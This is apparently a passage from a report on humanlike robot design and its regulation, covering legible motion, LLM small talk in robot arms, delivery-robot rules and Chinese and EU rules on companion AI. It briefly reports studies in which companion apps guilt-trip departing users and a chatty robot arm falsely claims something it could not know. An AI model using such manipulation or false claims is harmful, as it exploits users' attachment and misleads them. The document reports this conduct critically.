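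To plan such a path, the software needs a model of what an observer will infer. Suppose a pedestrian in a corridor is wondering whether an approaching robot will pass on the left or the right. For each side, the software calculates a cost, C, which is higher the less sense the robot's movement so far would make if it were going to pass on that side. The pedestrian's estimated belief that it will pass on the left is then

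P(left) = exp(−C_left/λ) / [exp(−C_left/λ) + exp(−C_right/λ)]

where λ represents inattention. If the robot has drifted left, C might be 1 for the left and 3 for the right. An attentive pedestrian (λ = 1) would be 88% sure that it was going left, but a distracted one (λ = 4) would be only 62% sure. The software looks for movements that make the robot's real intention clear early, while still avoiding collisions and making progress.

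In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested this approach with 45 people who walked up and down a corridor while a wheeled robot came the other way. The robot used five steering methods. The table shows how long before their closest point the person and robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance, and how competent people thought the robot was.

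| What the robot's movement was meant to show | Seconds before closest point | Competence (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, exaggerated as the encounter developed | 1.63 | 5.75 |
| Passing side, updated as the person moved | 1.16 | 5.66 |
| Passing side, fixed in advance | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| Nothing beyond avoiding a collision | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |

Showing the destination didn't help, because a robot in a corridor is obviously heading for the other end. Pedestrians need to know which side to walk on. At the participants' usual pace of 1.1 metres a second, the best method settled this when they still had nearly two metres to walk before they were closest to the robot.

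Better communication may not explain the whole improvement. With the best method, the robot also did 23% of the work of avoiding a collision, compared with 14% when it showed nothing. People may like a robot that gets out of their way. They didn't report that it was any easier to tell where the robot was going.

In a second experiment, another 45 people made the same walk while listening to a recording and answering questions on a phone. They rated the methods about equally, but still changed speed less abruptly with the best method than when the robot showed nothing. The method may therefore help pedestrians who are looking at their phones, although the participants knew they would meet a robot.

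Legible motion can slow a task down. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a task that people controlled jointly with a robot took 11.1 seconds when the robot moved legibly and 9.9 seconds when it didn't, a difference of about 12%, but users put in 27% less effort with legible motion. That trade-off might be worthwhile for a robot among strangers but not for a factory arm whose operator already knows every movement.

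### Lights, sounds and visible limits

A light can tell a pedestrian that a robot has broken down, which is hard to convey through movement. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) compares coloured lights with gestures, gaze and speech from a Nao robot. A pulsing white light asks for attention, a moving yellow one indicates a turn, and red indicates either a fault or an obstacle. People can already read the yellow light because they know car indicators, but a passer-by could confuse the two meanings of red. Signals also need to agree with each other. In the videos for *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), a robot displays the words for a right turn while its body turns left. A maker could use the same kind of mismatch to test which signal people follow when one fails.

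Blind pedestrians can't see a robot's lights, so it also needs to make some sound. *Auditory Localization and Assessment of Consequential Robot Sounds* (2025) describes an online study in which 182 people watched videos of robots with or without the noises they make. They disliked loud and high-pitched noises but preferred clear, informative sounds to silence, because these helped them predict where the robot was going. In a survey for *Hearing the Robot's Mind* (2024), 26 people found added sounds helpful for understanding a robot, but many also found them unpleasant. A pedestrian might tolerate an unpleasant sound for ten seconds, but people who live on the delivery route would hear it every day.

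A robot can also make its limits visible. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements that show both what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. For example, a robot that can't lift a parcel might grip it and strain upwards instead of stopping. Such movements improved people's opinion of the robot and made them more willing to work with it again.

A robot that can talk can tell people its limits before they run into them. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025), 120 people spoke to a social robot in a restaurant setting. They preferred the robot to say up front what it could do, and they spoke to it more conversationally when it did. Explaining what a robot can do also helps keep people from expecting too little of it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* points out that if nothing shows how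 a robot arm limits its own force, people may avoid it and never learn that they can work beside it.

The most urgent limit for a delivery robot to communicate is that it is stuck. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch, 2024) compared three ways for a robot to ask for help in a virtual-reality study with 24 participants. The robot spoke, expressed emotion or projected a simple game onto the ground, such as one in which people pushed it towards Pac-Man's ghosts. The game made people more willing to help, especially when helping took more effort. Speech seemed less polite, and emotional expression drew empathy but lowered people's confidence in the robot's abilities. However, commuters may not have time to play, unlike participants in an experiment.

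### Plain machines that talk fluently

Machinelike robots used to have limited speech, but large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now let a factory arm hold a conversation. In *See You Later, Alligator*, Pineda, Brown and Huang (2025) had 58 people build a structure from plastic pipes while a robot arm with no face fetched some of the pipes on request. The arm spoke only about the task with half of the participants and also made small talk with the other half.

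People reported far more rapport with the chatty arm (d of about 2.5), and all 29 who worked with it replied to its small talk. But they took longer to finish because they spent more time idle, and they were not reliably more eager to work with it again. Some felt pressure to keep talking, including one who felt bad about stopping the arm when it kept asking questions. When another asked whether it was the robot they had seen near an archway, the arm said "Yes, that's likely me", although it had no way of knowing. The researchers also had to exclude five of the 70 people they recruited because the speech software worked poorly with their accents, and those five would have had trouble getting their pipes on a real production line.

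In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (Pineda, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), 50 people worked beside a robot arm that either kept its small talk impersonal or referred to invented past experiences. People who worked with the more personal arm rated teamwork about 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale. That arm also spoke more, averaging 745 words per session compared with 610, so the lower ratings may be due to the extra talking rather than the invented experiences.

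A plain body might do little to limit what people expect of a robot once it can converse. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) identifies ten studies in which children strongly humanized characters that looked like a tree, an emu or a lagoon, because the characters responded so coherently. Children know talking animals from stories, so adults may not respond to a talking delivery box in the same way. But if they do, removing its eyes will not stop them from overestimating how much it understands.

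Makers can at least give the language model accurate information about the robot's body. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (Ashok, Babel and colleagues, 2026) examined the prompts, or written instructions, that researchers gave robots in ten studies. Nine of the prompts specified an identity, but none stated what the robot could sense, how it could move or what it had access to, and none had the robot disclose that it was using a language model. The paper offers a template with a section for each of these. For a delivery box, the instructions might say that it has no arms and can't open a gate. The model can still get this wrong, so the maker should test it by asking the robot to open a gate.

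A script may be good enough for a robot with only a few set tasks. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) found no reliable difference in usability between a scripted robot and one with a language model. The language model scored higher for perceived confidence, but people complained about long delays and inappropriate answers.

### A box, a box with eyes or a humanoid courier

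Suppose a company wants to deliver groceries in a busy town. It can build a plain box on wheels, the same box with animated eyes, or a humanoid that walks to the door with a bag. The scores below are judgements on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is better, so a high score for damage means little damage to the robot. "Weak" marks scores based on weak evidence.

| | Plain box | Box with eyes | Humanoid courier |
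|---|---|---|---|
| Being noticed | 3 | 3 | 4 (weak) |
| Being helped when stuck | 3 (weak) | 3 (weak) | 2 (weak) |
| Avoiding damage | 3 (weak) | 3 (weak) | 2 (weak) |
| Avoiding false expectations | 4 | 3 (weak) | 2 |
| Leaving the pavement clear | 2 | 2 | 3 (weak) |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 13 |

**Being noticed.** In Linz, most people looked at the box whether or not it had a happy face. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* cites a study in a Japanese mall where about half of passersby ignored a humanoid unless it spoke to them, even though humanoids are taller and less familiar than the box, which should make them easier to notice.

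**Being helped when stuck.** People in Tallinn freed plain box-shaped robots and people in San José freed ones with faces, but nobody has compared the two on the same street. A humanoid might get more sympathy, but a passer-by can push a box free with one foot and would have to lift a fallen humanoid.

**Avoiding damage.** Ouellette found people about as willing to harm a delivery robot with human features as one without. A humanoid robot also has more parts that can break, and it can fall from a greater height.

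**Avoiding false expectations.** Kopecka and Such's experiment supports a modest difference between a plain machine and a humanoid. A customer who sees hands may also expect the courier to put the shopping away. The score for eyes is a guess that they fall between a plain machine and a humanoid.

**Leaving the pavement clear.** Adding eyes to a box-shaped robot doesn't make it any narrower. A humanoid could take up less width and step aside, but this advantage has not yet been proven on crowded pavements.

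The plain box wins by one point, which isn't enough to settle the matter. If the box with eyes scored one point higher for help, the two boxes would tie. If the company weighted pavement space three times as heavily as each of the other criteria, the plain box and the humanoid would tie at 19. Nine of the 15 scores rest on weak evidence, including both scores that favour the humanoid.

The company should therefore start with the plain box and spend its money on movement that people can easily interpret, a turn signal and a clear way to ask for help. Eyes are cheap enough to try as well. A humanoid body might be worth buying if the robot has to climb stairs, but not to win goodwill.

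The case for a face and a pleasant voice is stronger for a care robot, because providing company may be part of its job and humanlike features helped most consistently in social settings. Its maker should still offer a plain version for help with bathing, and should give far more weight to the risk of creating false expectations. The case for a face is weakest for a factory arm, since eyes and a name made one seem less reliable in a Berlin study. Its maker would do better to show workers where the gripper will move next.

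### How many people a test needs

To find out whether eyes are worth adding, the company should choose one main measure in advance, such as how willing people are to help the robot. It should also decide how small a benefit would still be worth having. If half the people see each version, the number needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d.

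| Smallest effect worth detecting | People per group | Total for two versions | Total for all three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 | 63 | 126 | 252 |
| d = 0.15 | 698 | 1,396 | 2,793 |

The last column is more than one and a half times the one before it because three versions allow three comparisons, and each needs a stricter limit on false alarms. The smaller effect needs about 11 times as many people as the larger one. The pooled studies found an effect of 0.15 for empathy, so a company that hopes to win sympathy by adding eyes should plan for the larger test. Printed eyes cost so little that even a small benefit could justify them. A humanoid body would need a large benefit to justify its cost, and a smaller test could detect a benefit of that size.

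The company could test fewer people by showing everyone both versions. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5, 349 people would be enough to detect a d of 0.15. But people who see the same box with and without eyes can easily guess what the test is about and may give the answer they think the company wants.

A sensible first step is an online test in which the company shows people pictures of each version and asks what they think it can do, such as hear them or climb a kerb, then compares the answers with what it can actually do. A randomized street trial could then measure whether people help the robot, if the company counted everyone who passed. People who meet a robot on the same trip share the same weather, crowd and obstacles, so their responses are partly alike. With 20 people per trip and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the trial would need 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many people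 as if their responses were independent, or about 1,360 per group to detect a d of 0.15.

If the company tested only 126 people and found no reliable difference, it shouldn't conclude that eyes are useless. With an estimated d of 0.1, the confidence interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.45.

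## Rules on humanlike design, disclosure and attachment

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, outlines the proposal. A humanoid would have to indicate continuously that it is a robot while it is switched on. It would need a one-click control that turns off its emotional mode, and it would need the user's active agreement before any intimate physical contact. Makers would have to limit "excessive" emotional companionship and could not lead users into emotional dependence. Other clauses cover personal data and a tamper-proof code for each machine.

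None of this is in force. From 3 to 9 December the ministry is taking comments on the project to write the standard, a step that comes before consultation on a finished text. It is doing the same for eight other standards for humanoid robots, including ones on electrical and mechanical safety. Any of the ethical requirements could change or disappear before the standard is final.

Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. In June, UBTech launched the U1, a line of very lifelike humanoids sold for "emotional companionship", and by early July it had more than 13,000 pre-orders, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). That was over ten times the number of full-size humanoids it sold in 2025. The company insists that the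 robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". A limit on excessive companionship would still let UBTech sell companionship, so the rule's effect will depend on who decides what is excessive, and how.

### Other Chinese rules

Two days before the proposal, China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots of every shape. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, robots should carry prominent markers and must not imitate human identity in ways that could make people mistake them for humans. Developers of robots for children, elderly people and disabled people should also prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation.

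China also has binding rules on companion AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must tell users they are dealing with AI, must not induce dependence, and must stop promptly when a user asks to leave. They also may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors.

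The lawmakers were mainly thinking of apps, but the rules apply to text, images, audio, video and other formats, so a robot that talks like a companion app probably falls under them. The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, treat the companion rules and the standards for humanoids as layers of one framework covering conversation, on-screen characters and physical machines. The companion rules don't cover customer service and work assistants if they involve no ongoing emotional interaction, so most delivery robots and factory arms are exempt.

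The ordinary fine for a serious breach is at most 100,000 yuan, less than the price of UBTech's cheapest U1 (119,800 yuan). The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would hurt it far more.

### What Europe requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Users must learn this at the start of the first interaction. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* lists humanoid robots and companion devices among the products covered.

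For robots, the disclosure rule's effect depends almost entirely on what counts as "obvious". In July the Commission published non-binding guidelines on this, which will influence how national authorities enforce the law. It said then that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages, and by November the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted. AKOS's *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, says that the maker of a dancing robot with visible mechanical parts need not add a notice, because the robot is obviously a machine, but that a robot pet closely resembling a real animal needs one.

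Whether a robot is exempt also depends on its audience. The test is based on a reasonably well-informed and attentive person, but if a system is open to everyone, its provider has to consider children and older people as well. A Nao would almost certainly be exempt at an engineering conference but might not be in a nursing home.

Article 5 of the Act has banned some forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025. Companies may not use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. They also may not exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Suppose a companion robot tells a widower that it will be lonely if he goes out. A regulator would struggle to call it significant harm if he stays for another half-hour, but the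 case is much stronger if he stops seeing his friends or spends his savings on upgrades that the robot begged him to buy. The European Commission (2025) reserves these bans for the most serious risks, so they probably wouldn't cover most robots that plead with their users.

An older British statement of the same concern has no legal force. In 2010 two research councils brought together a group of experts who wrote five principles of robotics. The fourth says that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and that robots' "machine nature should be transparent". The group accepted that a robot might give an impression of real intelligence, provided that anyone who wanted to could "lift the curtain" and find out what it was. The Chinese proposal would instead have the robot disclose this throughout the day, without being asked.

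Some US states regulate companion chatbots. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, California requires disclosure that a chatbot isn't human whenever a reasonable person might think it is, and reminders every three hours for users known to be minors. The law exempts stand-alone voice assistants only if they don't sustain a relationship with the user, so it probably covers talking companion robots.

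### Do reminders reduce attachment or trust?

Telling people that they are dealing with a machine can greatly change their behaviour if they would otherwise have taken it for a person. For *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When the chatbot making the call identified itself at the start, purchases fell by about 80%. In the same year, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or cheat. People cooperated more often with software players than with human ones, but this difference disappeared when they knew they were playing with software. Schechtman's participants also did less to build a relationship when they thought they were writing to a program.

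In all three experiments, the notice or label changed what people believed about the other party. Someone who has paid UBTech 169,800 yuan for a robot already knows that it is one, so a notice saying so would not change what they believe.

A closer test is *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), by van Straten, Peter and colleagues. They introduced 144 children aged eight and nine to a Nao robot. Some learned that the robot lacked human capacities such as emotions and self-consciousness. These children saw it as less humanlike and trusted it less than the others did, but felt just as close to it.

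So the information reduced trust without reducing attachment, at least in one short meeting. It was also more specific than the notices that the new rules require. Van Straten and colleagues mention earlier research in which telling children only that a robot was a machine had not changed how they saw or related to it. If that is right, a badge that identifies a humanoid as a robot may have very little effect, and a notice explaining that it can't feel affection might have more.

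Adults also grow attached to robots they know are machines, as the soldiers, Roomba owners and dieters all did. Introducing a robot as humanlike has almost no effect in the pooled studies, so introducing it as a machine would probably have little effect either.

Reminding people that a robot is a machine doesn't reliably prevent overtrust either. People followed a guide robot through smoke even though it was obviously a machine. When a reminder does lower trust, it lowers trust in reliable robots as well as unreliable ones, so a patient might ignore a reliable robot's prompt to take a pill.

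China's companion rules call for a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Just Security reports that this applies to everybody, while Latham & Watkins connect it to users who show signs of dependence. On either reading, a man who talks to his robot for 90 minutes every morning and 90 minutes every evening would never trigger the reminder, although he would spend nearly 1,100 hours a year with the robot. Total weekly use would be a better trigger.

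The proposed humanoid standard avoids that gap because its notice would be continuous. A visible badge or coloured light is unlikely to bother anyone, but a voice announcing every few minutes that it belongs to a robot could annoy people, as Knight's talking seat-belt warning did. Blind users would still need something they can hear. For longer conversations, the European guidelines suggest repeating a spoken notice from time to time and also mention a short identifying sound, which seems a sensible compromise.

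There is little evidence that reminding people a robot is a machine reduces their attachment to it, and nobody seems to have tested months of reminders on people who live with one. The best argument for requiring a notice is therefore that it keeps people from mistaking a robot for a human, which will matter more as androids improve and as people talk to robots over the phone or through a door.

### Dependence, touch and the off switch

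The evidence is better for rules against particular tricks. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas and colleagues, found that some companion apps respond to a user's goodbye by trying to make him feel guilty or hinting at something he will miss. In the experiments, these messages increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly because users became curious or angry, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. China's rule that a service must stop when asked, without using further conversation to hold the user, covers such messages. A robot could also make a sad face or stand in the doorway, so the case for applying the rule to robots is at least as strong, though the experiments used only chatbots.

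A general limit on companionship is harder to defend. Kidd's dieters kept better records with a robot they had grown fond of, so their attachment probably helped make it useful. Evidence that companionship causes harm is difficult to interpret, because people who are already lonely may seek out machines. A 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but the researchers had not assigned them an amount of use, so it is unclear whether heavier use was the cause.

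Ending an attachment can also hurt. When China's companion rules took effect in July, the country's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down the custom characters that users had created, after about ten days' notice. Just Security describes people mourning characters modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. The rules did not require the companies to remove every character, but the meaning of "sustained emotional interaction" was unclear, so removal was the safest way to comply. A vague limit on "excessive" companionship could similarly lead companies to remove affectionate behaviour from humanoid robots, which would remain in people's homes after the change.

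The one-click switch at least leaves the decision to the user. No experiment has tested such a switch on a humanoid, but there is some reason to think it would do more than a badge. Service robots that express emotions tend to seem more humanlike, so turning off the emotional voice, wording and facial expressions would change something people respond to. The switch would have to turn off all three, because a flat voice from a smiling face might just seem eerie.

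However, the people most attached to a robot are the least likely to turn off its emotional mode. The standard could help them by requiring that the mode be off by default, so that owners have to choose it. It would also need to specify who controls the setting when the user has dementia, because a daughter who turns off the robot's affection may be protecting her father from a delusion or taking away the part of the day he enjoys most.

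Consent before intimate contact needs the least support from experiments, because people are entitled to decide who or what touches them. Research can still help determine how a robot should ask. In *Touched by a Robot* (2011), Chen, King and colleagues had a robotic nurse wipe the forearms of 56 people. The movement was always the same, but people liked it better when the robot said it was cleaning their skin than when it said it was comforting them. Unexpectedly, they tended to respond better when the robot gave no spoken warning first. That result was inconclusive, and a warning differs from a request because it gives the person nothing to decide. But it is a reason to test the wording before robots use it widely. Asking permission before every stroke of a sponge could make a bath unbearable, so one agreement at the start, with an easy way to stop, would probably work better.

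### Is a friendly face a deception?

A dispute about whether humanlike robots deceive people underlies these rules. In *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey argue that they can, even if nobody intends it. They focus on the person who ends up with a false belief rather than on the maker's motives. They consider the deception wrong when it does harm, for example when people overestimate what a robot understands and leave a child or a frail parent in its care. They want legislation to prevent such harm.

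Joanna Bryson, who helped write the British principles, has a different objection to humanizing robots. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), whose title she meant as a claim about ownership, argues that treating robots as persons diverts time, money and responsibility away from people. For example, a company whose robot injures someone would benefit if the public blamed the robot. The coal-mine experiments support this argument only slightly, because the evidence that a robot's looks affect blame is weak.

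In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger make a narrower complaint about designs that turn people's ingrained responses to human features against them, which they call "dishonest anthropomorphism". For example, if a robot looked away while someone undressed, she would take this as a sign of privacy, but she would be misled if another camera on the robot was still recording.

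John Danaher defends much humanlike design. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), he distinguishes a robot that displays a feeling it may not have from one that conceals an ability it does have. He mostly accepts the first, partly because people can also judge each other's feelings only from behaviour. He regards the second as a kind of betrayal. He would therefore agree with Leong and Selinger about the hidden camera, but not necessarily about a robot that says it missed its owner.

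Whether that second robot deceives anyone depends partly on what people believe. The adults in Wang and Krumhuber's study doubted that even social robots could feel much, so judging by their answers, most of them were not badly fooled. The Sharkeys' concern applies better to young children and people with dementia. It could also apply to adults who know that a robot feels nothing but act as if it does, such as a woman who tells a researcher that her robot has no feelings but still stays home because it seemed upset.

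European law already addresses part of the hidden-camera problem. An organization that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, so a care home would have to disclose that its companion robot was reading residents' moods. A family that bought the same robot for its own use wouldn't have to tell visitors, because the Act excludes personal use. This gap is significant because UBTech advertises that the U1 can recognize more than 20 emotions. Visitors who look closely can see that the U1 is a robot, but they can't see what it is measuring. There is only weak evidence that reminding people they are dealing with a robot helps, so it may be more useful to tell them about its sensors and what happens to the recordings.

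In *'Who's Johnny?'*, Kate Darling (2015) argues that encouraging people to see human qualities in a robot is desirable in some settings and worrying in others. Since people respond to how others introduce a robot, she suggests that the choice of names and stories could help to encourage this only where it is desirable. For example, a therapy robot might have a name and a personality, while a bomb-disposal robot might have only a serial number, so that nobody risks a life to save it.

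Her aim fits the pooled evidence well, because humanlike features helped consistently only in social settings. The evidence is less favorable to her method, since names and stories seem to have little effect, and some soldiers named their bomb-disposal robots themselves. A policy that varies with a robot's purpose would probably need to control features with stronger effects, such as emotional expression and personal conversation, and treat names as minor.

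### Robots that a rule for humanoids would miss

According to Stan, the Chinese ministry justifies a separate standard for humanoids by pointing to their humanlike interaction and simulated emotion. Neither requires a human shape. The international vocabulary for robotics, ISO 8373, defines a humanoid as a robot "with body, head, and limbs, looking and moving like a human". *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, a survey by HRI4Humanoids, a group that is developing standards, asks experts whether they agree with that definition. If China used it, its standard would cover a stiff plastic humanoid that hardly speaks but not Furhat, a talking robot head with a face.

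Rules on humanlike design would also fail to cover pet-like robots. *Hardware Companions?* (Friedman, Kahn and Hagman, 2003) analysed what people wrote in online forums about AIBO, Sony's robot dog. About 60% described it as having a mind or intentions, and a similar share as something they could have a social relationship with, but only 12% thought it had any moral standing. These were enthusiasts, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary owners, but they show how attached people can become to a plastic dog that nobody would mistake for a real one. Axelsson and Shevlin leave animal-like robots out of their account of humanlike design but suggest that similar arguments might apply to them.

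The table compares how three sets of rules would treat five robots. Several entries are inferences, and the first column of answers could change when China writes its standard.

| Robot | China's proposed humanoid standard | China's companion rules | EU duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelike android sold as a companion | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Plastic humanoid such as Nao | Covered | Only if it offers ongoing emotional interaction | Often exempt as obviously a machine |
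| AI pet that closely resembles an animal | Not covered | Unclear, since it doesn't imitate a person | Covered |
| Factory arm that makes small talk | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably exempt as obviously a machine |
| Vacuum cleaner that doesn't talk | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The European disclosure duty covers the lifelike robot pet because it applies when people could be mistaken about what they are dealing with. It therefore does little for someone who is devoted to a robot that is plainly a machine.

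Regulators could instead apply the rules on attachment to any robot designed to build an ongoing emotional relationship, whatever its shape. These rules would cover UBTech's android, a furry robot pet and a talking box sold as company for the elderly. They would exclude robot vacuum cleaners, which seems right because owners who name their Roombas are responding to very little that the maker put there. Axelsson and Shevlin's division of responsibility supports this. They also note that designers may build in human features without meaning to, so regulators should consider what the robot does as well as what the company says it intended.

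The hard cases would be robots sold for one purpose and used for another. A manufacturer could truthfully call Pineda's chatty robot arm a work tool, because its job was to fetch plastic pipes. If the arm remembered each worker's children and asked about them every morning, a regulator would have to decide at what point it had become a companion.

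## Rules for robots in public places and at work

Delivery robots use public pavements, and American states and cities have mostly regulated them as small vehicles. Rules on companionship hardly apply to most of these robots, because they form no lasting relationships with people.

### Delivery robots as small vehicles

Under Washington State Legislature's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2019), a company that uses delivery robots must certify once a year that it complies with the law, list every robot and pay $50 for each. It doesn't have to persuade an official that the robots are safe before it sends them out. A robot must weigh less than 120 pounds (54 kg) when empty, go no faster than 6 miles an hour and display an identification number with the company's contact details. Someone working for the company must control or monitor it, and the company needs at least $100,000 of liability insurance.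 Robots must also give way to pedestrians and bicycles, according to Banse's *Delivery robots are now cleared to drive on Washington sidewalks*.

The company must tell the local police within 48 hours if a robot injures someone or causes damage above a set amount. The fine for breaking the rules can't exceed a local parking fine, so a lawsuit is probably a greater risk for a large company.

Speed limits matter more than weight limits. A moving robot's energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so halving the weight halves the energy, but halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. A 54-kilogram robot at 6 miles an hour (2.7 metres a second) has about 200 joules. In Coral Gables, Florida, the vice mayor wanted a limit of 6 miles an hour, the robot company preferred 8, and the city settled on 7, according to the Miami Herald's *Changes are coming for the food delivery robots in Coral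 Gables*. A robot has 36% more energy at 7 miles an hour than at 6.

Low-energy collisions can still cause serious injuries, though. New Jersey's resource centre for cycling and walking, NJDOT BPRC, describes an October 2025 collision with a delivery robot in a Jersey City bike lane that left a cyclist with concussion and a broken collarbone. The robots there weigh up to 55 pounds and travel at up to 5 miles an hour, so their kinetic energy is at most about 60 joules, less than a third of what Washington would permit. The cyclist's own speed and the fall may have done much of the harm. The robot appeared to be leaving the scene until a bystander stopped it. An identification number would help a victim trace a robot that got away.

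Florida Senate's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025) gives a robot on the pavement "all the rights and duties applicable to a pedestrian", except that it must yield to pedestrians and not unreasonably interfere with them. These are traffic rights, such as using a crossing, and are unrelated to the robot's welfare. The state also requires at least $100,000 of insurance, but FindLaw's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025) shows that this minimum covers all of a company's robots together, so a company with a hundred robots needs no more cover than a company with one.

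Cities in Florida can't ban delivery robots or limit their number. The San Francisco Public Works Code, by contrast, allows them on pavements only for testing, and San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* lists a maximum of three robots per company and nine in the whole city. Nine robots are unlikely to get in many people's way, but they are too few to run much of a delivery business.

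### The Chicago pilot

Chicago's council took a middle course in September 2022 by approving a temporary trial of delivery robots. Companies need a special permit, normally for two years, and may operate only in certain zones, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022). The city's transport department promised to assess whether robots could work "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", a standard that, read literally, a robot would fail if anyone had to step aside for it.

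Coco Robotics began deliveries in Chicago in December 2024, and Serve Robotics followed in September 2025, covering 14 neighbourhoods, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). By then the city had proposed giving Coco more time and letting its robots carry advertisements, McDevitt reported in The Daily Line.

Josh Robertson, a resident of the Lincoln Park neighbourhood, started a petition against the pilot. He told WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) that his family's first sight of a robot "felt futuristic", but that the amusement wore off once they had to get out of a robot's way. The petition had more than 800 signatures in November 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Chicago residents push to pause delivery robot pilot*. It asked the city to pause the pilot until officials had published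 the city's findings on safety and disabled access, held a public hearing on them and on the effect on jobs, and set clear rules. By March 2026 the petition had about 3,700 signatures.

The petitioners have not won a pause, but Daniel La Spata, the alderman for the 1st Ward, refused to let the two companies expand across his ward after 83.7% of survey respondents strongly disagreed with the plan. People who dislike the robots had more reason to answer, so the figure probably overstates opposition in the ward.

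Then, in March, two robots, one from each company, smashed bus shelters within a week of each other. Chicago's mayor said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what needed to improve, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. At the end of August, a group of Coco robots clogged a pavement. The company blamed a "deployment error", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). In October, CBS News Chicago's *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* reported two class actions over the alleged collection of biometric data.

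The robots continued to spread despite this. Gray reports in *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* that Serve moved into part of the South Side with more than 48,000 residents in December 2026. The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the council extends it.

The council will find it hard to judge safety from the companies' reports. In 2025 the companies reported a handful of incidents in nearly 30,000 miles. If a handful means five, the true rate could plausibly be from one per 2,600 miles to one per 18,500. The companies and the people involved may also disagree about what happened. One man said he needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot. The company said he had walked away with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim for him.

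### Room for a wheelchair

Injury reports also leave out people who turned back because they couldn't get past a robot. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, wrote that a delivery robot had stopped on the dropped kerb she needed, leaving her in the road as the traffic lights changed. Nobody was hurt, so a law like Washington's would not have required the company to report the incident.

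Rhonda Anderson, the vice mayor of Coral Gables, made a similar complaint on behalf of wheelchair users. She said Serve's robots drove down the middle of the pavement and didn't move aside. The company replied that the middle is the safest place because it keeps robots away from people opening car doors or stepping in from the street. It added that if a robot can't move out of the way quickly, it will stop and wait for its remote supervisor.

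Both sides may be describing the same behaviour. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide is on a pavement 1.8 metres wide. If it keeps to one edge, it leaves 1.2 metres, which is more than enough for a wheelchair 0.7 metres wide. If it's in the middle, it leaves only 0.6 metres on each side, so the wheelchair can't pass. A robot that stops there has yielded in that it won't run into anyone, but the person in the wheelchair still has to back up.

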